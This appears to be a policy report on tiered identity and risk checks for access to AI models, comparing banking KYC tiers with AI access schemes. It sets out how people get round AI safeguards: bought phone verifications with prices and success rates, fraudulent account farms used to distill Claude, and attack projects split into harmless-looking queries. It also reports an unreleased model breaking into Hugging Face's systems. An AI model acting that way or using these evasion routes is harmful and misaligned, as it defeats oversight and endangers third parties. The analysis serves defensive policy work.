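Fixed caps also tighten as a currency loses value. The ₦300,000 balance limit was worth about $1,000 when the central bank set it in 2016, and about $200 at 2024 exchange rates. Mondaq's *Should In Person or Banking Hall Verification Still Be Mandatory* lists the same figure as the current limit. It also questions whether customers should still have to visit a branch for Tier 3, now that banks can check the two numbers remotely.

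A newer cap applies however well the bank knows the customer. Since July 2026, the Central Bank of Nigeria's *Additional Functionalities for Instant Payment* (2026) has barred anyone from sending more than ₦20,000 through a banking app in the first 24 hours after activating it. The limit also covers long-standing customers who move to a new phone. A thief who activates a victim's account on another device can therefore take only a small sum at first, and the victim has a day to notice.

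### Limited accounts for people the bank distrusts

Nigeria limits the accounts of customers the bank knows little about, while Singapore uses limited accounts for people the bank knows something bad about. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to PQ on the Number of Individuals*, banks may hesitate to serve applicants implicated in money laundering, loansharking or scams, especially if they can't confirm where the money came from. But a former prisoner without a bank account will struggle to receive a salary or pay rent.

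MAS therefore worked with the larger retail banks to offer limited-purpose accounts, which cover basic needs but have fewer functions and are monitored more closely. Banks must document their risk assessments and give people a clear way to have a rejection or closure reviewed. The Leader of the Opposition's *Bank Accounts for Ex-offenders* (2025) records a minister telling parliament that banks had offered more than 3,600 of these accounts between January 2022 and June 2024. The figure does not show how many people still had no account or how many holders offended again. The member of parliament who raised the matter had unsuccessfully appealed to six banks for a constituent, and MAS had replied that it could not force any bank to open an account.

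Singapore also restricts existing customers after misuse. FX News Group's *Singaporean authorities to restrict access to financial and telecom services* describes rules for scam mules, people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts. A mule may lose access to internet banking, card payments and cash machines, and may be unable to take out a new phone line. The authorities set the restrictions and their length according to the risk the person poses. An outright ban would be simpler to run but would also stop the person from being paid.

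### What the checks achieve, and whom they shut out

Account ownership in Nigeria rose after the country introduced the tiers, then stalled. In the World Bank's Global Findex surveys, 30% of Nigerian adults had an account in 2011 and 44% in 2014. The share slipped to 40% in 2017 and was 45% in 2021. The early rise is consistent with simpler checks bringing people in, but it doesn't prove that they did, because mobile phones and bank agents were spreading over the same years. The later stall suggests that documents were only one of several obstacles, which also included irregular income and distance from a branch.

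Opening an account may not help people much if the account can do very little. Customers in tiered schemes are expected to start at the bottom and move up, but CGAP finds that many people with few ways to prove their identity remain stuck in the lowest tier and barely use their accounts, partly because the limits make the accounts less useful. The authorities also learn little about these customers, because most of their money still moves in cash.

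Nobody has a good measure of how much crime the checks prevent. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities around the world seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. That is a very poor result for a system that checks nearly every bank customer, but the figure covers only seized money and leaves out launderers who gave up or paid more for a riskier route. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare laundering with and without the checks, which no country has done.

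Researchers have tested whether firms carry out the checks. In the *Global Shell Games* experiment, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. Of those that replied, almost half did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none. These were company-formation firms, not banks, and the emails went out more than a decade ago. But many of the firms were ignoring an international standard that had existed for years, and a criminal needs to find only one firm that does so.

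Honest customers can lose access to banking through de-risking, in which banks withdraw from a whole category of customer, such as money-transfer businesses or clients in a particular country. Banks sometimes do this because judging each customer separately costs more than the business is worth. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2018 that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for customers who would have brought extra anti-money-laundering scrutiny. Correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks so that money can cross borders, also reduced their business. The Bank for International Settlements counted about a fifth fewer of them in 2018 than in 2011, although the value of payments had grown. Low profits partly explain this, but banks also cited the cost of compliance.

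Banks did this even though FATF's standards never required it and the risk-based approach is supposed to prevent it. They did so because they have to pay to assess an unusual customer, while most of the harm from a refusal falls on other people.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

One proposed scheme to control access to biological tools is already called KYC, and banks' tiered accounts look like a ready-made model for AI. A user who has proved little about their identity gets a limited service instead of being refused. The main difficulty is deciding how to limit that service.

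A cap works for money because the harm grows with the amount. A criminal who gets hold of a Tier 1 account in Nigeria can keep at most ₦300,000 in it at any one time. Exploits have no comparable amount to cap, because one working piece of attack code may be enough to break into a hospital, and the attacker can reuse it against other targets. A daily limit on requests would slow down abuse that depends on volume, such as writing scam messages to thousands of people, but it would not block the first answer that contains working attack code.

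Restricting functions carries over to AI better. Tier 1 customers cannot send money abroad in any amount, and Singapore's limited accounts lack some features a criminal would want. An AI provider can offer a model that explains a software flaw and writes the repair but won't write the attack. Providers need to set these limits carefully, given what happened to Nigeria's least useful accounts. If Karin Holt can't test whether the repair works on the hospitals' server, she may stop using the model for security work or switch to one with no restrictions.

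Banks can also undo some of their mistakes by freezing an account while money is still in it, and investigators can sometimes trace a payment that has already left. An AI company can close an account but can't take back an answer, so it has less room to serve people first and check them later, at least for the most dangerous requests. Nigeria's withdrawal rule for Tier 2 suggests a compromise, in which the provider opens the account at once but holds back the risky functions until the check is complete. A provider could also copy the rule for newly activated apps by keeping stricter safeguards in place for a day after a user signs in on a new device, when theft is most likely.

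A customer's purpose is harder for an AI company to judge than for a bank. A bank sees less of a customer's activity, since it knows the amount, time and other party to a payment but not the conversation behind it. But payments are harder to fake than conversations. A launderer who wants a shell company to look like a furniture importer has to send real money to plausible suppliers month after month, while an attacker can claim to be a hospital's security engineer by typing a sentence. For ordinary accounts, FATF lets banks infer the purpose from the type of account, because a small savings account has only a few uses. A general-purpose AI model has so many uses that an AI company can infer almost nothing about why someone opened an account. It would have to ask for evidence, much as a bank asks for an invoice.

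Banks also work within institutions that AI companies mostly lack. The law specifies whom banks must check, supervisors inspect how they do it, and outside assessors judge the country's whole system. Banks have an office to which they can report suspicious customers. Nigeria's shared database can connect accounts at different banks, but an AI company acting alone can count only its own users' accounts. When a customer resells access through an intermediary, an AI company could look for the end user, much as a bank looks for the beneficial owner, but no international standard requires it to. OpenAI and Anthropic write the rules of their own vetted programmes and can loosen them if a competitor loosens its own.

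However, supervision hasn't always made banks more careful where care was most needed. It helped cause de-risking, because supervisors punished lax checks more heavily than needless refusals. AI companies without a supervisor face different pressures. They lose revenue if they turn customers away, and their reputation suffers if a user carries out a serious attack. But a small group of users, such as independent security researchers or scientists in a country with unfamiliar documents, brings in little revenue, so refusing the whole group may well be cheaper than examining each applicant. An AI regulator that copied only the penalties from banking would make such refusals more likely. The February 2025 changes, under which supervisors should also watch for overcompliance, came more than a decade after FATF made the risk-based approach mandatory.

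FATF's argument about exclusion applies only partly to AI. People without bank accounts fall back on cash, which meets most of their needs and leaves little trace, so keeping them in a monitored account can help the authorities as well as the customer. Someone whom an AI company refuses can run a downloaded model unmonitored. If that model is nearly as capable, the refusal prevents very little, and the company can no longer see what the person is doing. A strict check is easier to justify if the downloaded model is much weaker, because the refusal then keeps a dangerous ability out of reach. The right level of checking for a capability therefore depends partly on what people can get without any check, which can change whenever a developer releases new model weights.

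## Deciding how much risk an access request carries

An AI provider has to judge the risk of a request by indirect signs, because there is no sum of money to grade. The signs are what the model can do in tests, which safeguards the user wants lifted, what the user plans to do, how many requests the user sends, and whether the user gets a copy of the model. Each sign misses some of the risk, and proposals for grading access differ largely in which signs they use.

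### What each measure captures and misses

Most schemes start with the model's tested capability. Differential access, a 2025 strategy for giving cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, rates models from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model that reaches 2 in one area of security and 5 in another counts as a 5. Developers can test a model before release to estimate the most that any user could get from it.

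That estimate can be too low. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that results depend on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and custom scaffolding to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. A capability score is also the same for every user, so it cannot distinguish the hospital engineer Karin Holt from the would-be attacker Daniel Moss.

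Regulators sometimes use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a cheaper substitute for capability tests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. De Mooy (2026) objects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers can deliberately stay under a limit, that better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute, and that cheap additional training can change what a model can do without putting it over the limit. Toh and Jain would therefore raise a system's rating for high compute but would not treat low compute as proof of safety.

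A provider can also look at which safeguards the user wants lifted. If Karin Holt asks for the ordinary model without its filter on exploit code, the extra risk comes from the answers the filter would have stopped. Capability tests don't measure this risk, because a powerful model with working safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one with none. The risk also depends on how broad the change is. Lifting a filter on exploit code leaves the biology filters in place, while relaxing a general limit, such as how much the model remembers between sessions, could help with misuse in any field.

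Judging a request's risk by the safeguards it would remove works only if those safeguards are effective. If users can easily get around a filter, removing it adds little danger, and the provider will overestimate the request's risk. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a downloadable Llama model for under $200 of computing, so providers should assume that safeguards of that kind offer almost no protection once a user has the weights.

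The declared use can reveal what no test of the model would, such as whether Karin Holt is attacking her own server or somebody else's. But people can lie about it. Toh and Jain face a similar problem with developers, who might describe a powerful system as a teaching aid. Under their scheme, a declared purpose can raise a system's tier but never lower it. A provider could treat users the same way, so that a plan to test a waterworks would raise the risk rating but a claim to be a student would not lower it. Honest applicants who describe their work fully would then face more checks than those who stay vague. Providers can reduce the incentive to be vague by refusing vague applications for risky capabilities.

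Volume of use is the easiest sign of risk to measure, since a provider can count requests without reading them. Carter and Butchello (2026) suggest in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that heavy users could face additional verification. They wrote the report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. But a laboratory may run thousands of harmless proteins through a model, while an attacker needs only one answer. Volume is therefore more useful for deciding when to review an account than for judging the original access request.

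### NTI's four risk levels

Whether users access a model through a host or download it determines how much control the provider keeps. Carter and Butchello build their framework, which NTI published in January 2026, around this distinction. The framework covers biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. University laboratories produce many of these tools.

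A tool's level depends mainly on how far someone could misuse it, for instance to make a pathogen more harmful or help it evade detection. Carter and Butchello name three features that may justify a higher level: the developer trained or validated the tool with new experimental data, it can produce working designs very different from anything in nature, or it works across many kinds of organism. The table combines their examples with their access rules.

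| Risk level | Example | Full model, including weights | Hosted access with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | All users | All users |
| 2, low | Covers protein or genome sequences from many domains of life, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus common in gene therapy that evade existing immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
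| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on the effects of variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

Above level 1, hosting lowers the required proof by one step. Anyone could use the general sequence model, which is at level 2, through a hosted API without a check, but someone who wanted the weights would have to confirm an email address or phone number and show a link to a suitable institution or group. The hosted version of the gene-therapy tool, at level 3, requires that same light check. A scientist who wanted to download the tool would also have to give a reason and might have to show a government ID.

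Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only people who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that companies also have commercial reasons for such arrangements.

Withholding the weights does not help much if a developer publishes the code and training data, because a skilled user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. For tools at levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello want licences that forbid passing the model on. They also suggest letting users work with the weights inside a protected system that blocks downloads.

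The lower requirement for hosted tools assumes that someone monitors their use. Carter and Butchello admit that many methods of monitoring biological tools are underdeveloped, and that laboratories with few resources or high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even a simple registration process. Hosting also makes a tool easier to use, because users don't need their own computers or the skill to run the code. NTI's framework counts this as a benefit to scientists in poorer institutions, and it is, but it helps unskilled attackers in the same way. A level 2 tool that is open to everyone through an API could therefore reach a larger number of dangerous users than a download that few people know how to run.

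The levels are meant for developers who cannot commission a full risk assessment, which would also consider how likely an attacker is to succeed and which other steps would hold the attacker back. Each level applies to every use of a tool, so a student who asks a level 4 model a trivial question faces the same check as someone who asks it for a dangerous design.

### Tiers for users and tiers for systems

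Under differential access, developers would first judge how risky a capability is, then who wants to use it. They would promote low-risk capabilities widely, sometimes as open weights. They would vet defenders who want riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a select few. When vetting, they would consider an organisation's maturity (how securely it could use the model) and its criticality (how much others depend on the organisation). In one illustration, a major operating-system developer gets the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can use it to write exploits that demonstrate a flaw, but not to get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary version.

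Identity checks under this strategy deal mostly with organisations. A developer might verify an applicant's legal status, review its security practices and run background checks on the staff who would use the model. Staff would sign in with hardware keys and, for the riskiest models, might have to work at secured terminals in a controlled building.

Toh and Jain grade the system, from teaching models in tier 1 to the most capable ones in tier 3. They give it a separate rating for its capability, its autonomy, the field it operates in, and its declared use and safety record. The highest rating decides:

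T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Autonomy is scored separately, from 0 for a system that only answers prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources, create further agents or change how it runs. The top two scores move a system towards tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in tier 2. Identity verification may begin in the upper part of tier 2, and in tier 3 every use can be traced to an accountable party.

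The two proposals would treat Karin Holt's hospitals differently. Differential access addresses the risk that attackers can probe a hospital with better tools than its own staff have, so patients' dependence on the hospitals is a reason to help them get the model. If their security is weak, a specialist firm could run it for them. Toh and Jain's tiers address the risk that a hospital's own tool is misused or fails. A system for use in critical infrastructure belongs in tier 3, so the same dependence would probably mean more proof and closer supervision.

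The proposals also differ on who should run the tiers and whether there is an upper limit. Differential access leaves the decisions mainly to developers and aims to give at least some defenders access to even the most dangerous capabilities. Toh and Jain want public bodies to assign the tiers, and they set a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system, however well its users have proved themselves. The proposals could be combined below that ceiling, with the system's tier setting the minimum proof required and the applicant's role determining who gets access first.

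### How a test result restricts access

Company safety frameworks base restrictions on the results of capability tests. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which still applied to the company's decisions in August 2026, has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs security controls, and it needs safeguards against misuse before it is released outside the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* says that a model at Critical also needs safeguards during development.

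These thresholds restrict individual users only indirectly. When a model crosses one, the company adds refusals and filters to the public version, and professionals who need what those safeguards block must apply for an exception. The capability test determines when the company needs an access programme, but the company must still decide who qualifies for it.

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a single high-level goal. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical for its Astra model. Without waiting for confirmation, it paused internal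 work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and limited the model's access to networks and tools.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later but kept its strongest cyber capabilities from general users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this restriction would also prevent some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own weaknesses.

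Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out the protections required at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provision for external review, with notes on the levels in an appendix. Risk reports can cover dangers that fixed levels did not anticipate, but outsiders can more easily tell whether a company has broken a fixed rule.

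### Why a level does not stay right

A rating can become too low within months. In 2025, the proposal for differential access judged that promoting access widely was probably right for much of the AI then available, because the models did not yet threaten public safety on a large scale. A little over a year later, OpenAI had a model at the Critical level. OpenAI had not yet specified how to respond to that level when AI Lab Watch reviewed its 2025 framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as models approached its thresholds. Another unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models, and no check on customers would have prevented the break-in.

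An approval can also become outdated as models improve. If a provider approves a security firm in January to use "the current cyber model", the firm may have a far more powerful tool by December without anyone having reconsidered its application. Providers could avoid this by approving users for a stated level of capability and checking them again when a new model exceeds it.

A risk rating can also become too high when others release equivalent capabilities. RUSI finds that downloadable models have sharply narrowed the gap with closed models on cyber tests, although closed models are still better at the hardest reasoning about exploits.

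How quickly a level should fall depends on the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model's help with what people could do using the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline like that can keep a restriction in place after it has stopped being useful. Comparing each model with the best free tool of the day is worse, because small gains can add up to a large one that may never trigger a check. If each new model improves on the free tools by 10%, and the free tools then catch up, ability rises by 61% over five rounds even though no single release looks important.

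Competition can also lower requirements. AiNews highlighted a provision that lets OpenAI adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's current policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A company that keeps its checks while a rival offers the same capability without them may lose customers and prevent little misuse. But if every company relaxes its checks for this reason, the least careful one sets the standard for all. A rival's hosted model is a weaker reason to relax checks than downloadable weights, because the rival can still tighten its rules, but nobody can recall weights that have been downloaded.

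### A project in harmless-looking pieces

Suppose Daniel Moss wants to break into a company. Over two weeks, he asks how to identify the software on a public server, how a published flaw works, how to write a program that sends network requests, and how administrators store passwords. A networking student might ask all four questions. Each request is low-risk by itself, so a provider that rates the project by its riskiest request will rate the whole project low-risk too. Using the highest rating makes sense when one factor can cause the harm alone, but it misses danger that comes from a combination of factors.

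The provider would have to rate the account's history as well as each new request. Carter and Butchello propose monitoring the pattern of a user's queries, possibly with AI agents that look for suspicious sequences, and following up on any warnings with the user. This requires the provider to store and analyse more of what people write. Security firms have good reason to resist, since their requests may describe unfixed weaknesses in their clients' systems.

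Even an accurate monitor would mostly flag honest people when attackers are rare. If ten of a million users were preparing an attack, a monitor that recognises 90% of attackers and wrongly flags one honest user in a thousand would catch nine attackers and flag about 1,000 honest users. Banning everyone flagged would be indefensible, but a step-up check, such as asking what the work is for, might be reasonable.

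Even if an identity check limited Moss to one account, it would not show the provider what he asked another company's model or a downloaded one. This problem is worse when software agents make the requests. De Mooy argues that dangerous capabilities increasingly come from systems of models that call one another and share tools and memory, while legal duties apply to individual models. A provider may see only a routine subtask from an agent that sent its other subtasks elsewhere.

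NTI requires a specific project for downloading level 4 tools, and a similar requirement might partly solve the problem for hosted tools. If users describe the whole project before getting access, the provider can compare later requests with that description, much as a bank compares payments with the stated purpose of an account. Moss can still invent a project, but he then has to keep his questions consistent with it. However, no provider would ask for a project description for the low-risk requests in this example.

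### Who sets the level, and who can see the criteria

Developers set most systems' tiers today. Toh and Jain consider this fast but note that nobody independent checks the result. Thresholds in law carry more authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain would prefer an independent body to certify each system's tier against published evaluations, though they concede that the science of these evaluations is at an early stage.

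The Dukakis Institute, a policy group, credits OpenAI with unusually full disclosure about Astra. But it objects that OpenAI wrote the threshold, designed the scale and made the assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether Critical matches any other developer's level. Publishing a definition does not solve this, because a security firm can read what Critical means and still not know whether two companies would ask it for the same proof.

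Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal that deals with who gets early access to powerful cyber models. It takes coordinated vulnerability disclosure as its example, the practice of giving software makers time to repair a flaw before researchers publish it. When developers choose early users privately, the proposal argues, they may overlook whole sectors whose technology they do not know, and give the chosen firms an advantage over competitors. A public framework should answer five questions:

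- Who is eligible? The proposal favours organisations whose disruption would harm security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology could yield important findings.
- What must participants do? They should handle the model securely, test in a structured way, and share what they learn.
- How does access widen? It should expand in phases so that defenders have time to make repairs.
- Who convenes and coordinates? Existing bodies that bring government and industry together could do it.
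- Who defines the rules? The framework should specify forbidden uses, who enforces the rules, and the consequences of breaking them.

Four employees of Comcast, a large internet provider, wrote the proposal, and Comcast would probably qualify under the first answer. The proposal's criterion favours large operators over an independent researcher, who would have to qualify by showing unusual promise. Attackers can also learn from published criteria what to imitate. That matters less if the criteria require evidence that is hard to fake, such as confirmation from an employer whom the AI provider contacts independently.

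The US government has kept its own threshold secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to certain "covered models" for up to thirty days before release. A classified threshold determines which models count. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) described a lawsuit against federal agencies over the secrecy. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the range of models it covers among the unknowns.

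De Mooy accepts that governments may review powerful models and keep some of their tests secret, but argues that a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether a model will need review. Export controls have long worked this way, combining public limits, such as those on encryption key length, with classified methods of assessment. The government's process also includes a list of roughly 100 approved organisations, with no published rules for joining it. A firm left off the list cannot tell whether it failed a security test, lacked the right contacts or was never considered. RUSI notes that the EU's AI Office, by contrast, requests information and evaluates models under powers set out in published law.

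One US government restriction in 2026 judged risk by citizenship, which an identity document can establish. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An email address does not show a customer's citizenship, and Anthropic suspended the models for everyone for nineteen days. Passport checks could have let it keep serving Americans, but they would also have excluded thoroughly vetted foreign engineers while admitting American attackers.

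## What email, phone, payment, document and face checks establish

Once an AI provider has rated the risk of a request, it needs a check that reduces that risk. Email, phone and payment checks reveal little about who a user is, but phone and payment checks make each new account cost money, which helps when the risk comes from people who open thousands of accounts. Document and face checks tie an account to a named person. They are more of a burden on honest users, and in independent tests some products made far more mistakes than others.

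### Email addresses

To check an email address, the provider sends it a link to open or a code to enter. A user who does this has shown that they could read that inbox at that moment. The provider still doesn't know whether the user is a person or a script, has other accounts, or gave a true name. The check costs the provider almost nothing and takes an honest user about a minute. But new addresses are free, so the check adds very little to the cost of opening more accounts, even a thousand.

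Under NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, an emailed code can confirm that the provider has a working contact address. Codes help verify identity only if they go to a postal address or a phone, so an email check does not support any identity assurance level.

An address at an employer's domain is more informative. If Karin Holt replies from the hospitals' domain, the provider learns that she has an account there, though not what her job is. NIST also suggests checking how long an email or phone account has existed, because an old account gives a little more confidence than one opened last week. This doesn't burden honest users unless they have just changed their address.

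### Phone numbers

Entering a code sent by text shows that the user can receive messages at a particular number. Phone numbers usually cost money, so this check makes extra accounts more expensive. Researchers can measure the added cost from the prices of vendors who openly sell phone verifications for fake accounts.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of these prices in December 2025. The research paper behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), describes tracking prices daily across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The team identified seventeen vendors, focused on the ten with the most traffic, and calculated the index from four of them at a time. The last column of the table shows the average price multiplied by a thousand.

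| Country of the number | Average price of one verification, year to July 2025 | Price of a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

These averages cover many kinds of service, so they are only a rough guide to what an AI account would cost. Prices also vary by platform, with worldwide averages of $0.08 for Meta, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

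Some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. If a buyer pays the average US price of $0.26 for every attempt, including failures, a thousand working accounts would cost about $1,240 at the lower success rate (1,000 × $0.26 ÷ 0.21) and less than $290 at the higher one.

The University of Cambridge attributes much of the difference to the type of number. Many platforms can block virtual numbers, which communications companies sell in bulk to businesses, but they struggle to tell a physical SIM card in a vendor's rack from one in a customer's phone. A provider that blocks virtual numbers can therefore raise a fraudster's costs without asking most users for anything more. It will also turn away some honest people who make their calls over the internet.

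Phone numbers for passing checks are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo ID. The strength of a phone check therefore depends partly on telecoms law, which an AI company doesn't control. Someone who wants accounts in bulk can use numbers from the cheapest country the company accepts. The company could demand more from users in countries where numbers are cheap, but that would burden honest people there because of how their governments regulate SIM cards.

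The law can also change these prices. In April 2025, the United Kingdom passed legislation against SIM farms, which hold thousands of cards. By September 2025, a Russian ban on registering accounts for other people had led vendors to suspend Russian verifications, so the market has changed since the $0.08 price in the table was recorded. Vendors based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries.

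A phone account can support IAL1 under NIST's guidelines, but a texted code without the accompanying record checks does not support any level. The check is quick for an honest user, but it gives the provider a number that many people keep for years and use across many services. It also excludes people who have no phone of their own.

### Payment cards and accounts in bulk

A successful card payment shows that the user had a working payment method. The card may belong to an employer, a relative or the victim of a theft. The issuing bank has identified its customer, as the due diligence rules require, but it doesn't pass that information on with an ordinary payment.

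A bank account, like a phone account, can help support IAL1 if Karin Holt shows that it is hers, for instance by reporting the exact amount of a tiny deposit made to it. Charging her card would not be enough. People without bank accounts often can't pass either check.

The size of the payment deters few abusers. A thousand accounts at the $5 that OpenAI required for its lowest paid API tier would cost $5,000, but that money buys requests the abuser wanted to make anyway. The price of a ready-made account is a better measure of how much trouble the payment check causes.

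DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* lists a shop that asks $30, $45 or $70 for an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform that normally requires a payment card. A thousand accounts would cost $30,000 to $70,000, at least 115 times as much as a thousand US phone codes. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the payment check. These are one shop's asking prices, and the three prices probably reflect how much credit or computing capacity comes with the account, which a buyer would value regardless of the payment check.

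Even the higher sum may not deter a company. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. At the average US price, phone codes for 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,240, which is trivial for a company that trains large models.

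Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it based these attributions on network addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

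Across the three campaigns, the average account conducted fewer than 700 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might have in a few weeks. A per-account usage limit would have had to be very low to stop the campaigns. But Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, which averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. The developers also bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

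Payment details were more useful for finding DeepSeek's accounts than for keeping them out. Anthropic noticed that the accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. A provider that accepts a fraudster's card may still learn later that the same card paid for many accounts.

After the campaigns, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. It could apply a document check to every direct customer, but some of the fraudulent accounts were on other companies' cloud platforms. Customers there go through only the platform's sign-up checks, unless the developer and the platform agree on stricter ones.

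### A document and a selfie, step by step

A remote document check has five parts, though a company may combine or reorder them. Suppose a provider asks Karin Holt for her driving licence.

She first photographs the licence with her phone. NIST requires the provider to capture the image during the session and to look for signs that a physical document is in front of the camera. Software or a trained employee then examines the licence for security features and signs of tampering. If the licence has a barcode or a strip of machine-readable text, the software compares that with the printed details.

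The provider then compares the details on the licence with reliable records. It must also confirm that the person named on it has not died. An AI company that accepts documents from most of the world is unlikely to have access to such records for every country. Without them, the check doesn't meet even the requirements of IAL1.

For the face match, Karin Holt takes a selfie. Software converts her face and the portrait on the licence into sets of numbers, calculates how similar they are, and accepts the match if the similarity score reaches a threshold. Finally, a liveness test checks whether a real person is in front of the camera. In an active test, she has to do something, such as turn her head, while a passive test only analyses the images.

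If the applicant passes the identity check, NIST requires the provider to send a notice to an address or phone number it has confirmed, with instructions for anyone who didn't take part in the check. This gives a victim of identity theft a chance to object.

The parts guard against different kinds of fraud. The document and record checks are meant to detect false documents, the face match is meant to detect genuine documents used by someone other than their owner, and the liveness test is meant to detect when something other than a person is in front of the camera. An excellent face match therefore can't make up for a poor document check.

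Wybitul estimates that each check costs less than $2, so a provider would pay less than $2,000 to check a thousand users. For honest users, the larger drawbacks are that they must hand over personal data and might be wrongly rejected.

### How often document and face checks fail

A false acceptance occurs when a check passes something it should have stopped, such as a forged licence. A false rejection occurs when it stops something genuine. A false acceptance rate of 10% means that one forgery in ten gets through. The share of approved users who are frauds is a different figure, because it also depends on how many frauds apply.

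Face matching has its own names for these errors. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) defines them for a threshold τ:

False match rate = pairs of different people scoring τ or more ÷ all pairs of different people

False non-match rate = pairs of the same person scoring below τ ÷ all pairs of the same person

A higher threshold lets through fewer impostors but rejects more genuine users, so a vendor that advertises only one of the two error rates omits information customers need.

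The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products for all three kinds of check in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. The table compares some of the results with NIST's limits. The comparison is approximate for liveness because NIST limits how often an impostor passes the whole system, while DHS measured how often the liveness test alone classified an attack as a real person.

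| Check | Product or limit | Fraudulent attempts accepted | Genuine attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | NIST limit | 10% | 10% |
| Document | System 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Document | System 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% |
| Face match | NIST limit | 0.01% | 1% |
| Face match | Shufti | Below 0.01% | Below 0.68% |
| Face match | Paravision | Below 0.01% | Below 0.08% |
| Liveness | NIST limit | Below 7% | No limit given |
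| Liveness | Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |
| Liveness | Idemia, active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Liveness | Active system 2 | 0% | About 6% |

The document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only two of the seven products met DHS's minimum standard for stopping forgeries, and that four rejected too many genuine documents. System 4 rejected nearly all the genuine documents and accepted more than a tenth of the forged ones. One product did well on both measures.

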